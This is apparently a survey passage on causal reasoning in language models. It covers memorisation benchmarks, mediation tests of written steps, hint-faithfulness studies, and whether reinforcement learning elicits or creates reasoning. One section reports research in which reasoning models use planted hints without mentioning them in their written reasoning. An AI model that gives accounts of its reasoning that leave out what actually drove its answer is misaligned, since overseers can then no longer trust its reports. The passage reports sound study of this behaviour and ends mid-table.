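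The effect of written steps also depends on the question. For *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote three multiple-choice questions about each of 4,145 passages: what caused an event, what would happen after some new action, and what would have happened if the past had been different. On the questions about what caused an event, GPT-5 scored 93.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 93.5%, close to the human score of 95.8%. These questions presuppose that the event has a cause in the passage, so a high score is not evidence that a model would reject a false link.

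A step-by-step prompt lowered accuracy at finding the cause in a passage by 0.7 to 5.1 points in all nine models that don't reason by default. The passage already contains the cause, so there may be little to work out, and extra reasoning gives a model more chances to switch to a different option. The same prompt helped six of the nine on questions about what would have happened if the past had been different, where the answer isn't in the passage. Training a model to reason also helped more on these questions. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next beat the ordinary version by 6 points on them (70.6% against 64.5%), but by less than a point at finding causes (90.4% against 89.6%).

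## Do the written steps show that the model understands the link?

A model can write the correct steps between a cause and an effect without understanding them, because it may have memorised them from its training text. If it also gives an answer, the written steps may have had no influence on that answer. Researchers test for memorisation by changing the material so that memory is less help, and they change the steps to find out whether they affect the answer.

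### Causal parrots

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue that language models recite causal facts instead of working them out. In their example, a scientist can discover that air gets colder with altitude by taking measurements in many places, but a model can pick this up from Wikipedia. Some of what people write is false, so a model that learns this way will pick up false claims too. That would explain why models get some causal questions right and others wrong.

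The argument draws on a theorem in causal inference that observing a system doesn't tell you what would happen if you changed something in it, unless you also make assumptions about its causes. For example, countries that eat more chocolate per person have more Nobel laureates per person, probably because wealth leads to both. In the researchers' simplified version, half of all countries are rich. Half of the rich countries eat a lot of chocolate and, independently, half of them have many laureates, while poor countries have neither. A quarter of all countries therefore have many laureates, but half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate do. If every country started eating a lot of chocolate, still only a quarter would have many laureates.

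Nobody could work out from figures on chocolate and laureates alone that wealth explains the pattern. A model trained on text doesn't have to, because people have already written that explanation. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a model answers a causal question correctly only if its training text contained the fact and repeating it was the best way to reduce the training loss.

The written steps don't prove that the model understands the link. To prove it, researchers would have to identify where the causal facts in the training text came from and show that those facts minimise the loss, and they consider both all but infeasible. They instead tested whether models give correct causal answers, which can't settle the question because a model can produce a correct answer through either recall or reasoning.

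One of their tests, a set of 20 questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", comes closer. GPT-3 answered 45% correctly, and two other models of its generation answered 50% and 20%, although always saying yes would have scored 75%. GPT-4 got all 20 right, but the questions may have been in its training data, because an earlier version of the paper was public before OpenAI trained the model. GPT-4 also got all six questions right in a set that used invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong". Almost no one will have written about what causes Quab, so GPT-4 was probably applying a rule rather than recalling a fact. It could still have learned the rule from text and be applying it mechanically, even where the rule fails, as in the chain from cold weather to strokes.

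Learning a fact from text also doesn't rule out understanding it. Most people who know that mountains are cold never measured the temperature there, but they can still understand the fact if they can use it in a new case. Lampinen and colleagues trained agents only to imitate records of experts' behaviour, and the agents could then discover and use causal links that never occurred in the training data. With the help of explanations, the agents learned even from data in which the possible causes always occurred together. However, they could run experiments when tested, which a model explaining Turkey's lost working days can't do.

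### Questions from recent news

If models rely on recall, they should do worse on events that happened after their training. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested this with CausalProbe-2024, a set of 3,461 questions based on BBC and Guardian articles published between January and April 2024. The training data of the four tested models ended between September 2021 and August 2023.

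GPT-3.5 wrote the questions for the easy and hard versions. In the easy version, the model has to pick the right cause or effect. The hard version adds false cause-effect pairs made up to mislead it. A third version, which GPT-4o mini wrote, has between one and four right answers per question. The table compares the first two versions with older sets of questions:

| Correct answers | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 3 8B | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Opus |
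|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (before 2011) | 75.2% | 93.7% | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| e-CARE (source text before 2020) | 68.4% | 77.8% | 81.4% | 86.1% |
| CausalProbe, easy | 61.6% | 71.5% | 73.2% | 75.8% |
| CausalProbe, hard | 56.5% | 65.2% | 67.1% | 69.2% |

Chi and colleagues distinguish two levels of causal reasoning. At level 1, a model retrieves causal knowledge from its weights or the prompt, and at level 2 it deduces new causal knowledge. They conclude from the drop that current models can reason only at level 1.

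The sets differ in more than age, though. Misleading options make a question harder even if the event is old. Some of the questions may also be faulty. When the researchers gave each of 260 hard questions to three volunteers, at least two agreed with the official answer on 232 of them (89%).

Human scores help separate the effect of harder questions from the effect of new ones. On e-CARE, people were right 92% of the time, about 6 percentage points more than Claude 3 Opus. On a sample of 20 hard CausalProbe questions, 17 volunteers averaged about 87%, 18 points more than Claude's score on the whole hard set. The larger gap suggests that something about the new questions was especially difficult for the models, but 20 questions are too few to measure the gap precisely.

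Chi and colleagues also tried to confirm that the models hadn't seen the material. They measured how surprising the least predictable words in a text were to a model, assuming that unfamiliar text contains more surprises. For Llama 3 8B, the average surprise of the least predictable fifth of the words was 12.98 on e-CARE but only 7.29 on the easy version of CausalProbe. Under that assumption, the lower number should mean that the CausalProbe text was more familiar, but Chi and colleagues take it as a sign that the text was new. The number may be lower just because GPT-3.5's prose is easy to predict. The publication dates are better evidence that the articles were new.

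Even new articles can describe familiar kinds of events. A model that has read about many floods can guess why a flood in 2024 closed a school. The researchers acknowledge this. Such guessing makes the results harder to interpret, because a correct answer may still rely on recall and a wrong one may only mean that the question was misleading.

Asking the models to reason step by step barely changed their scores. Claude's rose from 69.2% to 70.1% on the hard version, and GPT-3.5's fell from 67.1% to 66.7%. The reasoning could be at most 128 tokens long, so this is weak evidence about models that reason at length.

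Repeating the test with newer models would need newer articles, since models trained after April 2024 may have seen the originals.

### Removing the familiar names

In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced the names of things in existing questions with placeholders. "Smoking" might become X₁ and "cancer" X₂. If a question contains all the information needed to answer it, a model that reasons from that information should do equally well with either version.

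The tests covered nine open-weight models with at least 70 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max. Average accuracy fell from 64.2% to 57.5% on CLadder's questions about what would happen if someone intervened, and from 81.1% to 63.0% on e-CARE.

The drop on e-CARE is weak evidence about reasoning, because answering its questions requires knowing what the words mean. With the nouns replaced, the question about the copper block would read roughly that X₁ holds an X₂ in his X₃, and nobody could tell that X₂ conducts heat. CLadder is a better test because its questions supply the probabilities. But some of the altered questions are garbled. One still mentions people who "drink coffee", then asks whether "X₂ coffee" makes an alarm more likely to ring. Another, as printed, asks for the probability of the wrong variable. These errors may explain part of the drop.

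The models also had to answer without writing any steps. Yu and Zhou separately tested DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers. Its accuracy fell by only 3.2 points on CLadder and 15.1 on e-CARE. That suggests written reasoning makes a model less dependent on familiar words, although about a fifth of R1's outputs contained no usable answer.

### Why-questions about people and places

The questions in *CommonWhy* require a model to combine facts that may never have appeared together in print. One question is why An Chang-ok couldn't have voted for Choi Kyu-hah as president of South Korea. One accepted answer is that An was born in 2003, after Choi became president in 1979. Others are that An isn't a South Korean citizen and that the public didn't elect Choi.

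To produce 15,000 such questions, the researchers had GPT-5.1 suggest general rules, such as when a traveller needs no visa. Two people checked each rule, and a program then filled it in with people, places and events from Wikidata. Half the questions are about entities with many entries in Wikidata, and half are about more obscure ones. Both halves use the same rules, so a difference in scores should reflect how well known the entities are rather than how hard the reasoning is.

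GPT-4o judged whether each answer was equivalent to an accepted one:

| Correct answers | Well-known entities | Obscure entities |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 68.5% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 43.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.4% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.6% | 40.9% |

All five models did slightly better on well-known entities. With 7,500 questions in each half, chance alone could produce a difference of about 1.5 points, so o3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 may not be any better on well-known entities than on obscure ones. If the models had mainly been repeating what they had read about famous people, the gap should have been larger.

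The low overall scores are harder to explain, because a model may not know when An was born, may fail to connect the date with the election, or may give a good reason that isn't on the list. Even the answers that GPT-4o accepted often contained claims that neither Wikidata nor Wikipedia supported. Many of the questions are also about rules and eligibility, which differs from explaining how coal smoke makes people ill.

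Neither CausalProbe nor CommonWhy reports results for the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The scores above therefore don't show what the best current models can do.

### Could a model answer WikiWhy from memory?

*CommonWhy* objects that most WikiWhy questions can be answered word for word from Wikipedia, so a model may only need to remember the article. This is a fair criticism of the task of finding the cause, because Ho and colleagues took every cause from a Wikipedia article.

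It applies much less to the explanations. Crowdworkers wrote the steps, often because they were missing from the article. The claim that Turkey lost 1.4 million working days to coal power may come from Wikipedia, but a worker wrote the sentence "Sick and dead people cannot work."

GPT-3's results also don't look like memorisation of the articles, because it did far worse when it had to find the cause as well as explain it. If it had memorised the articles, it should have found the cause easily.

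A model could still draw on memory for its explanations, since the workers may have borrowed from the article, and newer models may have trained on WikiWhy itself.

### Changing the steps to see if the answer changes

Even if a model didn't memorise its steps, they may have no effect on its answer. Causal mediation analysis can test this. It divides a cause's influence on an effect into the part that passes through a mediator between them and the part that doesn't. In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) treat the question as the cause, the written steps as the mediator and the answer as the effect.

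In one of their examples, the question is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan. GPT-4 writes that Poseidon is the Greek god of the sea and Vulcan the Roman god of fire, so the answer is no. The researchers then change "Vulcan" to "Neptune". In the new steps, both are gods of the sea and have similar roles, so the answer is yes.

Next they put the original question about Vulcan together with the steps about Neptune. If the answer changes to yes, the steps influenced it. They also do the reverse, putting the question about Neptune together with the steps about Vulcan, to see how much the question matters when the steps stay the same. Over many questions, this gives two measures:

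indirect effect = accuracy with original question and steps − accuracy with original question and changed steps

direct effect = accuracy with original question and steps − accuracy with changed question and original steps

Accuracy here must be measured against the correct answer to the original question. If a model is right 90% of the time with its original steps and 50% of the time with changed ones, the indirect effect is 40 percentage points.

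The table gives the effects, in percentage points, for two OpenAI models that wrote their own steps. StrategyQA contains general-knowledge questions like the one about Poseidon.

| | StrategyQA | School mathematics | Causal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, changed steps | 15.3 | 56.3 | 21.1 |
| ChatGPT, changed question | 9.1 | 1.0 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4, changed steps | 40.0 | 21.0 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4, changed question | 22.2 | 30.0 | 48.0 |

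Paul and colleagues report that GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when they changed its written steps, a figure that matches the average of its three indirect effects. On causal questions, changing the question affected both models more than changing the steps did.

The researchers also gave steps written by GPT-4 to other models. The effect of changing these steps depended heavily on the model's training. On StrategyQA, accuracy fell by 24.5 points for LLaMA-2-7B but by only 8.4 for its chat version, which Meta had trained further on human feedback. In mathematics, the drops were 27.5 and 1.4 points. On causal questions, the effect was below 9 points for every model in this part of the study, but the smaller models were already close to guessing, so their accuracy could not fall much.

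A small indirect effect can mean either that a model ignores its steps or that it checks them. Someone asked about Vulcan should notice that a paragraph about Neptune describes the wrong god. GPT-4 did something similar in mathematics, where it often treated the changed steps as mistakes and wrote correct ones. That lowered its score on this measure, even though correcting a mistake requires reading the steps closely. Paul and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't show the model's internal reasoning.

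### Training a model to use its steps

Paul and colleagues developed FRODO to make answers depend more on the steps. It uses two small models, one that writes the steps and another that uses them to answer.

The first model trains on pairs of explanations and learns to prefer the correct one to one that is irrelevant or leads to a different answer. This is the DPO method described earlier. The second model's training has three parts:

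- With correct steps, it learns to give the correct answer.
- With steps that lead to a wrong answer, it learns to give that wrong answer.
- It learns to give the correct answer a clearly higher score after correct steps than after wrong ones.

The second part keeps the model from learning to answer from the question alone, because the same question now has different answers depending on the steps.

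With T5-large, a model with 770 million weights, FRODO was 4.7 to 5.7 points more accurate on four question sets than ordinary fine-tuning on steps and answers. With the larger T5-3B, it raised the indirect effect from 32.2 to 39.9 points on StrategyQA and from 29.2 to 31.2 on QuaRel, a set of questions about how one quantity affects another. It also scored 2 to 3 points higher on StrategyQA when trained only on other question sets.

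FRODO's accuracy gains show that following the steps can be useful when they are mostly right. But the training also teaches a model to follow bad steps to a wrong answer. A model that had learned this perfectly would get the top score for depending on its steps and would never correct a mistake in them.

### Hints that reasoning models don't mention

In another test, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model changes its answer to C, the hint probably influenced it. The researchers then check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

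*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models, but still often leave them out. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that used a hint mentioned it in only 1% to 20% of cases.

Later results are higher but vary widely. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion weights. Their faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method predicted a model's score better than size did. Differences in models, hints and scoring rules could all contribute to the gap between these results and those of Chen and colleagues, so no single percentage describes how faithful reasoning models are.

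Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers makes models more faithful. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* suggests that it may explain why reasoning models are more faithful. But *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes a 2026 experiment in which this training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy. The experiment is stronger evidence than a comparison of finished models, which differ in many other ways. Rewarding only the answer does not directly train a model to mention everything that influenced it.

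When a model uses a hint without mentioning it, the steps it wrote may still have affected its answer. For example, the steps may have left two answers open, and the model may have used the hint to choose between them. *Lie to Me* notes that researchers distinguish tests with planted hints from the broader question of whether reasoning is faithful without them.

### Facts inside the model that it doesn't write down

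A model can also use an intermediate fact without writing it. Suppose someone asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The tower is in France, and that fact links it to the answer, Paris. A language model processes the question in a series of layers, and researchers can look for "France" in the earlier ones. One tool for this, the logit lens, turns the numbers in a middle layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last.

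*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) used the logit lens on two-step questions like this. The results suggest that the model it studied had represented the intermediate entity (France, in the example) by the fifth layer, and the probability of the final answer began to rise in later layers.

Finding the intermediate fact in the model's internal representation doesn't prove that the model uses it, since it could be a by-product. A stronger test is to change that representation and check whether the answer changes. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that intermediate results appear in the middle layers and influence the final answer.

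It is less clear whether models generally work this way. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) points out that a model might instead treat "capital of the country where it stands" as a single relation and go directly from the tower to Paris. These studies also deal with facts about entities rather than causes. To apply their method to coal and working days, a researcher would have to check whether the model represents air pollution and illness internally before it writes anything.

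If a model has already worked out the answer internally, the steps it writes afterwards may be a reconstruction. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites evidence that models sometimes settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. It also describes a study in which models trained on the output of larger models often retrieved an answer from memory and then wrote plausible steps to justify it.

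### True steps and faithful steps

A step is faithful if it reflects what determined the model's answer, and a true step may not do this. A model that picks coal because of a professor's hint can still write correctly that coal smoke makes people ill, without mentioning the hint. A false step can also be faithful. A model might have the false belief that coal power stations give off a gas that makes people sleep late, write this down and choose coal because of it. The step is faithful if removing the belief would change the model's answer.

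A researcher could test whether the later steps depend on the earlier ones even in the simplest version of WikiWhy, where the steps don't have to justify a choice. If the researcher changed "Burning coal pollutes the air" to "Coal mines often collapse", a model that builds each step on the last should go on to write about injured miners. If it still wrote about people breathing dirty air, it would probably be following a familiar explanation of coal's effects instead of the changed step.

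## Does training create the ability to reason or bring it out?

A base model is a language model that has been trained to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Later training that improves its reasoning may create an ability the base model lacked or bring out one it already had but seldom used.

If training only brings out the ability, the base model should sometimes produce the same reasoning when someone samples it many times or prompts it well, whereas if training creates the ability, the trained model should solve problems that the base model never solves. Most of the relevant experiments compare one model before and after reinforcement learning, usually on mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3 can't test either prediction, because they are different base models.

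### Success in many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is right. If each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others, then for one problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 20% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts but never solves the second. Their average scores are:

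| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11% | 33% | 62% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Training has quadrupled the score for a single attempt, but the model can now solve only half of the test however often it tries.

Researchers don't know p, so they draw n samples, count the number that are correct, c, and calculate the chance that k of the n samples, picked at random, include at least one correct one. This chance is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

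### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. On six sets of mathematics problems, they compared base versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, ranging from 7 to 32 billion weights, with copies trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every set when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, one of the sets, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The base models might have done even better with examples in their prompts, but they were given none.

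In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily. A base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though that test used only two problems.

Distillation trains a model on reasoning written by a stronger one. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output stayed well ahead of the base model, however many attempts each was given per problem. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add new ways of reasoning, whereas current reinforcement learning makes existing ones more likely.

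However, a correct answer at large k may be a lucky guess. Answers on the AIME, an American mathematics competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Picking one at random would give a pass@256 of 23% and a pass@1024 of 64%. A model's guesses aren't uniform, but wrong reasoning can still end in the right number.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those with a success rate above zero but below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 such problems it had solved. On AIME 2024, it had one for five of six, leaving out one unclear case. The trained models' figures were similar, at 23 of 25 and four of six. The base models also caught up on programming tasks, where a solution has to pass a set of tests and is very hard to guess.

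Even a sound solution can be too rare to matter. Random typing would eventually produce a proof, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, so the elicitation hypothesis means little without a limit on k, the number of attempts. Failure is also inconclusive, because a model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%.

### What changes when a score rises

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. With sampling, the base model already solved them in 23.5% of attempts, and it solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Many of these successes were therefore fairly likely before training. The paper adds that longer training can bring modest real gains in reasoning.

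A model can also fail because it runs out of room. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models with the models their training started from, on physics and mathematics. The starting models could already reason at length. Yang divided each change in pass@1 into three parts:

- Finishing: the model gives an answer before it reaches the token limit.
- Reliability: the answers it finishes are right more often.
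- Reach: it solves problems that the starting model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse.

With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, how often the models finished accounted for 82% of the change. Yang selected problems on which the trained models finished more often and scored higher at the 4,000-token limit. The trained models scored 68% on these problems and the starting models 44%, but the starting models scored 80% with 64,000 tokens.

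Reliability rose where the starting models had enough room to improve, but reach never grew by more than 2.1 points on any problem set. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just five (3.5%) held up under further sampling or a close reading. The small gains in reach are more striking because a problem counted as out of reach after only eight failed attempts, which makes gains easier to find. The main physics set left out problems that another starting model never solved, which limited how much reach could grow, but a check on 671 unfiltered problems also found little growth.

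Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the tokens that account for the difference between a base model and its trained counterpart. They had Qwen3-4B-Base solve 120 AIME problems and replaced its next token with the trained model's most likely one only where the two models' most likely tokens differed, which was about 4% of the time.

| Method | pass@1 |
|---|---|
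| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's top choice wherever the two differ | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice wherever the two differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The borrowed tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain. At k = 256, this mixture solved 67.5% of the problems, more than the trained model's 61.4%, because it kept more of the base model's variety.

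The solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% means the trained model chose about 250 tokens in each. It chose them based on everything written so far, and they could include the decisive step. The result for "Alright" is better evidence of elicitation, because the word recovered 35% of the gain even though it contains no information about any problem. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) edits the training data and retrains the model to test how associations in the data make such openings work.

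### Steering a base model

Researchers can also make a base model reason by changing its internal state. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to the numbers that a layer passes on. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used this to test what reasoning models had learned:

1. They sorted the sentences a reasoning model writes into 5 to 15 categories, according to the model's internal state. The categories include steps such as checking a result.
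2. For each category, they trained a vector that makes the base model write that kind of step.
3. The base model then solved problems. Wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, a program read the category from the reasoning model's internal state and applied the matching vector to the base model.

The tests covered nine pairs of base and reasoning models, using GSM8K and two harder sets of mathematics problems. For the four reasoning models trained only by reinforcement learning, steering the base model closed 76% of the gap on average. In the best large-model result, steering raised a 32-billion-weight base model's GSM8K score from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the reasoning model's 97.2%. For the other five, trained partly or wholly on written demonstrations of reasoning, steering closed only 11% of the gap.

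Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already carry out, while distillation teaches new ones. This agrees with the pass@k results for distillation. Controls on two of the models support the method, since randomly chosen categories cut recovery from about 77% to 20–28%, and random vectors made the base model worse. But poorly trained vectors could also explain the low recovery for distilled models.

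Reasoning well includes checking results at the right time, and here the reasoning model determined the timing. Steering therefore shows that the base model can carry out the steps, but not that it could organise them alone. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found a similar limit. A vector taken from a base model made the reasoning model go back and revise its work, but did not make the base model do so. The base model represented something relevant to revision without using it to revise.

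*NeuReasoner* (2026) uses prompts alone, without training, to guide each step of a model's reasoning. In several areas it matched or beat models trained to reason, but it had more trouble with tasks that involve risk and uncertainty.

### Evidence that training creates something new

The best-known evidence that training creates the ability to reason is ProRL (2025), which trained models by reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. According to the summary in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), the trained models could solve some problems that the base model couldn't, even with extensive sampling. Yang's analysis includes the later ProRL v2. On physics, at the token limit used in training, that model's entire gain came from finishing more of its answers. This shows that long training can raise a score without enabling a model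 to solve new problems, but it doesn't refute the original claim, which concerns other problems and a different measure.

Abdulsalam and colleagues wanted to know exactly what a model had seen before reinforcement learning, so they pretrained a small one on an artificial language. Its rules replace short strings with single letters. For example, "ae" becomes "c", and "bc" becomes "a". The model must reduce a long string to one letter within 256 tokens. Reducing the harder strings one rule at a time would exceed that limit, so the model has to find shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a".

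Even with 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only well-formed answers with the right final letter, the model solved such problems within 16 attempts. It first got better at single steps and later combined them into shortcuts, which it reused. The pretraining data contained no shortcuts.

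The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on the task of simplifying logical circuits. They first taught it single steps by supervised fine-tuning. The model then solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the token limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits within 16 attempts at four increasing levels of difficulty. In 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that training had neither demonstrated nor required.

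This is good evidence that training can build a method the earlier model practically never used. But the token limit made the problems hard, and with more tokens the earlier model might have solved many of them one step at a time. Training built a new procedure from familiar parts, and whether that counts as creating an ability depends partly on the definition.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) replaces the two categories with four. Training can stabilise behaviour that is already likely, amplify behaviour that is rare but reachable, or discover behaviour that ordinary sampling wouldn't reach, for example through search. In the fourth case, rewards alone aren't enough, and the model needs new information or tools.

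The formula for an answer's advantage, which sets how strongly GRPO reinforces it, shows why rewards alone may fail:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one of the eight answers is right, its reward is 1 and the average is 0.125. The right answer gets an advantage of about 2.6, and each wrong one gets about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem. If the model solves a problem one time in a thousand, more than 99% of groups of eight contain no right answer.

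This also helps explain why reinforcement learning failed with the smallest model in Lu and colleagues' experiment with causal graphs, since that model's attempts at reasoning rarely succeeded. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a growing view that reinforcement learning improves what a model can already do and may produce new behaviour only near the limit of its abilities.

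Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to extend the range of problems a model can solve. They sampled each model 256 times per problem and picked 20 problems that it almost never solved or just failed to solve. A teacher model wrote solutions to these problems, and the model trained on the solutions before undergoing reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than the base models', whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

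The teacher's solutions evidently mattered, but about 60 of them can't have taught a model much mathematics. They may have shown it a way of working, such as trying several approaches, that it could apply to what it already knew. So a higher pass@256 isn't clear proof either that training created the ability to reason. These experiments also use open models with at most 32 billion weights, and provide little evidence about much longer training of the largest models.

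### Learning a causal rule from nothing

Training clearly creates an ability if the model starts with none. In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) taught the rule of transitivity (if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C) to a network with 67 million weights and no pretraining. The network trained on 175,000 generated examples such as "X1 causes X2. X2 causes X3. Does X1 cause X3? Yes." The variables had random names and formed chains of three to six, and the researchers reversed randomly chosen causal links in some chains.

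The hardest test shuffled the sentences, reversed some arrows and used chains of up to nine variables. The table shows the share of correct answers, without exemplars for the three larger models:

| Model | 3 variables | 6 variables | 9 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99% | 85% | 90% |
| Phi-3 (3.8 billion weights) | 88% | 79% | 79% |
| Gemini Pro | 75% | 76% | 74% |
| Small model | 100% | 86% | 76% |
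| Small model, trained without reversed arrows | 78% | 65% | 61% |

The small model beat Gemini Pro at all these lengths and Phi-3 at most of them, but it was well behind GPT-4 on longer chains. *Teaching causal reasoning to language models*, a workshop abstract about the method, says that models this small can also surpass GPT-4. That holds for a second rule, d-separation, which uses the arrows to determine whether two variables are independent once the values of certain others are known. In networks of five variables with many branches, a small model trained on this rule scored 70%, compared with 53% for GPT-4 and about 50% for guessing. With twelve variables, the same model fell to 52%, level with GPT-4.

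Since the small model started from random weights, training must have created whatever ability it has. It did not memorise its examples, because it could handle longer chains and new arrangements. But it had not fully learned the rule either, because it got worse as the chains grew. The variety of the examples mattered a great deal, as the last row of the table shows.

The rule is also narrower than causal reasoning. The model contains no information about coal or lungs, and it would accept the chain from cold weather to fatal strokes because each link holds.

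Vashishtha and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the same kind of examples. Training on transitivity raised its F1 score on Corr2Cause, the puzzles about correlation, from 0.18 to 0.37, compared with 0.29 for GPT-4. The fine-tuned model's accuracy was 70%, still below the 85% it could get by always answering no. Training on d-separation raised accuracy on questions about that rule in another benchmark, CLEAR, from 60% to 70% in yes-or-no form and from 33% to 50% in multiple-choice form. The published percentages are consistent with a test of only 30 questions of each kind, so the gains would be three and five questions.

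The source of Llama's improvement is unclear. Its pretraining text surely included examples of transitivity, so the fine-tuning examples may have taught it the rule or just prompted it to apply the rule consistently. The researchers could have tested whether fine-tuning elicited an existing ability by checking whether a good prompt had the same effect. They suggest that GPT-4 may have learned to reason about causal graphs from similar, less tidy examples on the web.

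### Code and conditional statements

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting and Improving the Causal Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models*, provide the figures for such a test, though they use them for another purpose. They suspected that models learn about causes from program code. Stories usually list events in chronological order and leave the causal links unstated, whereas an "if" statement specifies what has to happen before something else does.

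The experiments used two tasks. In abductive reasoning, the model gets the start and end of a story and writes the event that explains the ending. For example, a story starts with Scott loving his trumpet and ends with his dad buying him a new one for his birthday, and the model has to supply what happened in between. This makes the task fairly close to causal explanation. In counterfactual reasoning, one event in a story changes and the model rewrites the ending, altering as little as possible.

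The researchers compared three general models with related models trained on more code. With ordinary text prompts, CodeLlama scored 57.2 BLEU on the counterfactual task, against 18.7 for Llama 2. On the abductive task, the gap between them was much smaller (5.6 against 4.8), and the code version of Qwen1.5 scored lower than the general one (4.9 against 6.4).

The third pair was Codex and text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI made by training Codex further to follow instructions. Codex scored higher on both tasks, so the later training may have weakened an ability or made it harder to bring out.

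Liu and colleagues also wrote the tasks as code, with each event as a function and an "if" statement connecting cause to effect. These prompts helped most models, and they must have done so by bringing out an ability the models already had. Swapping the functions, so that the code gave the wrong causal structure, lowered BLEU scores by 17 points on average.

Human ratings suggest that causal reasoning accounts for only part of the benefit of code prompts. Raters compared one model's outputs, Mixtral's, from code and text prompts. On the counterfactual task, they preferred the code prompt's endings for staying close to the original in 51% of cases and the text prompt's in 10.5%, but the two were nearly even on whether the new ending made sense (23% to 21.5%). On the abductive task, the code prompt had a clearer advantage in overall coherence (31.5% to 21%).

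Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on 4,085 programming exercises with conditional statements, none of them about everyday causes. One exercise was to check whether a piece of text contains only letters. All three models improved on both tasks, and with text prompts they improved more than models trained on a random sample of code. The researchers conclude that conditional statements strengthen causal reasoning in general.

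But they also tested the original models with one exemplar in the prompt. Their BLEU scores with text prompts allow a direct comparison:

| Model and task | No exemplar | One exemplar | Fine-tuned, no exemplar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, abductive | 4.8 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| Qwen1.5, abductive | 6.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek, abductive | 10.7 | 9.8 | 11.3 |
| Llama 2, counterfactual | 18.7 | 49.9 | 48.4 |
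| Qwen1.5, counterfactual | 0.0 | 63.4 | 52.4 |
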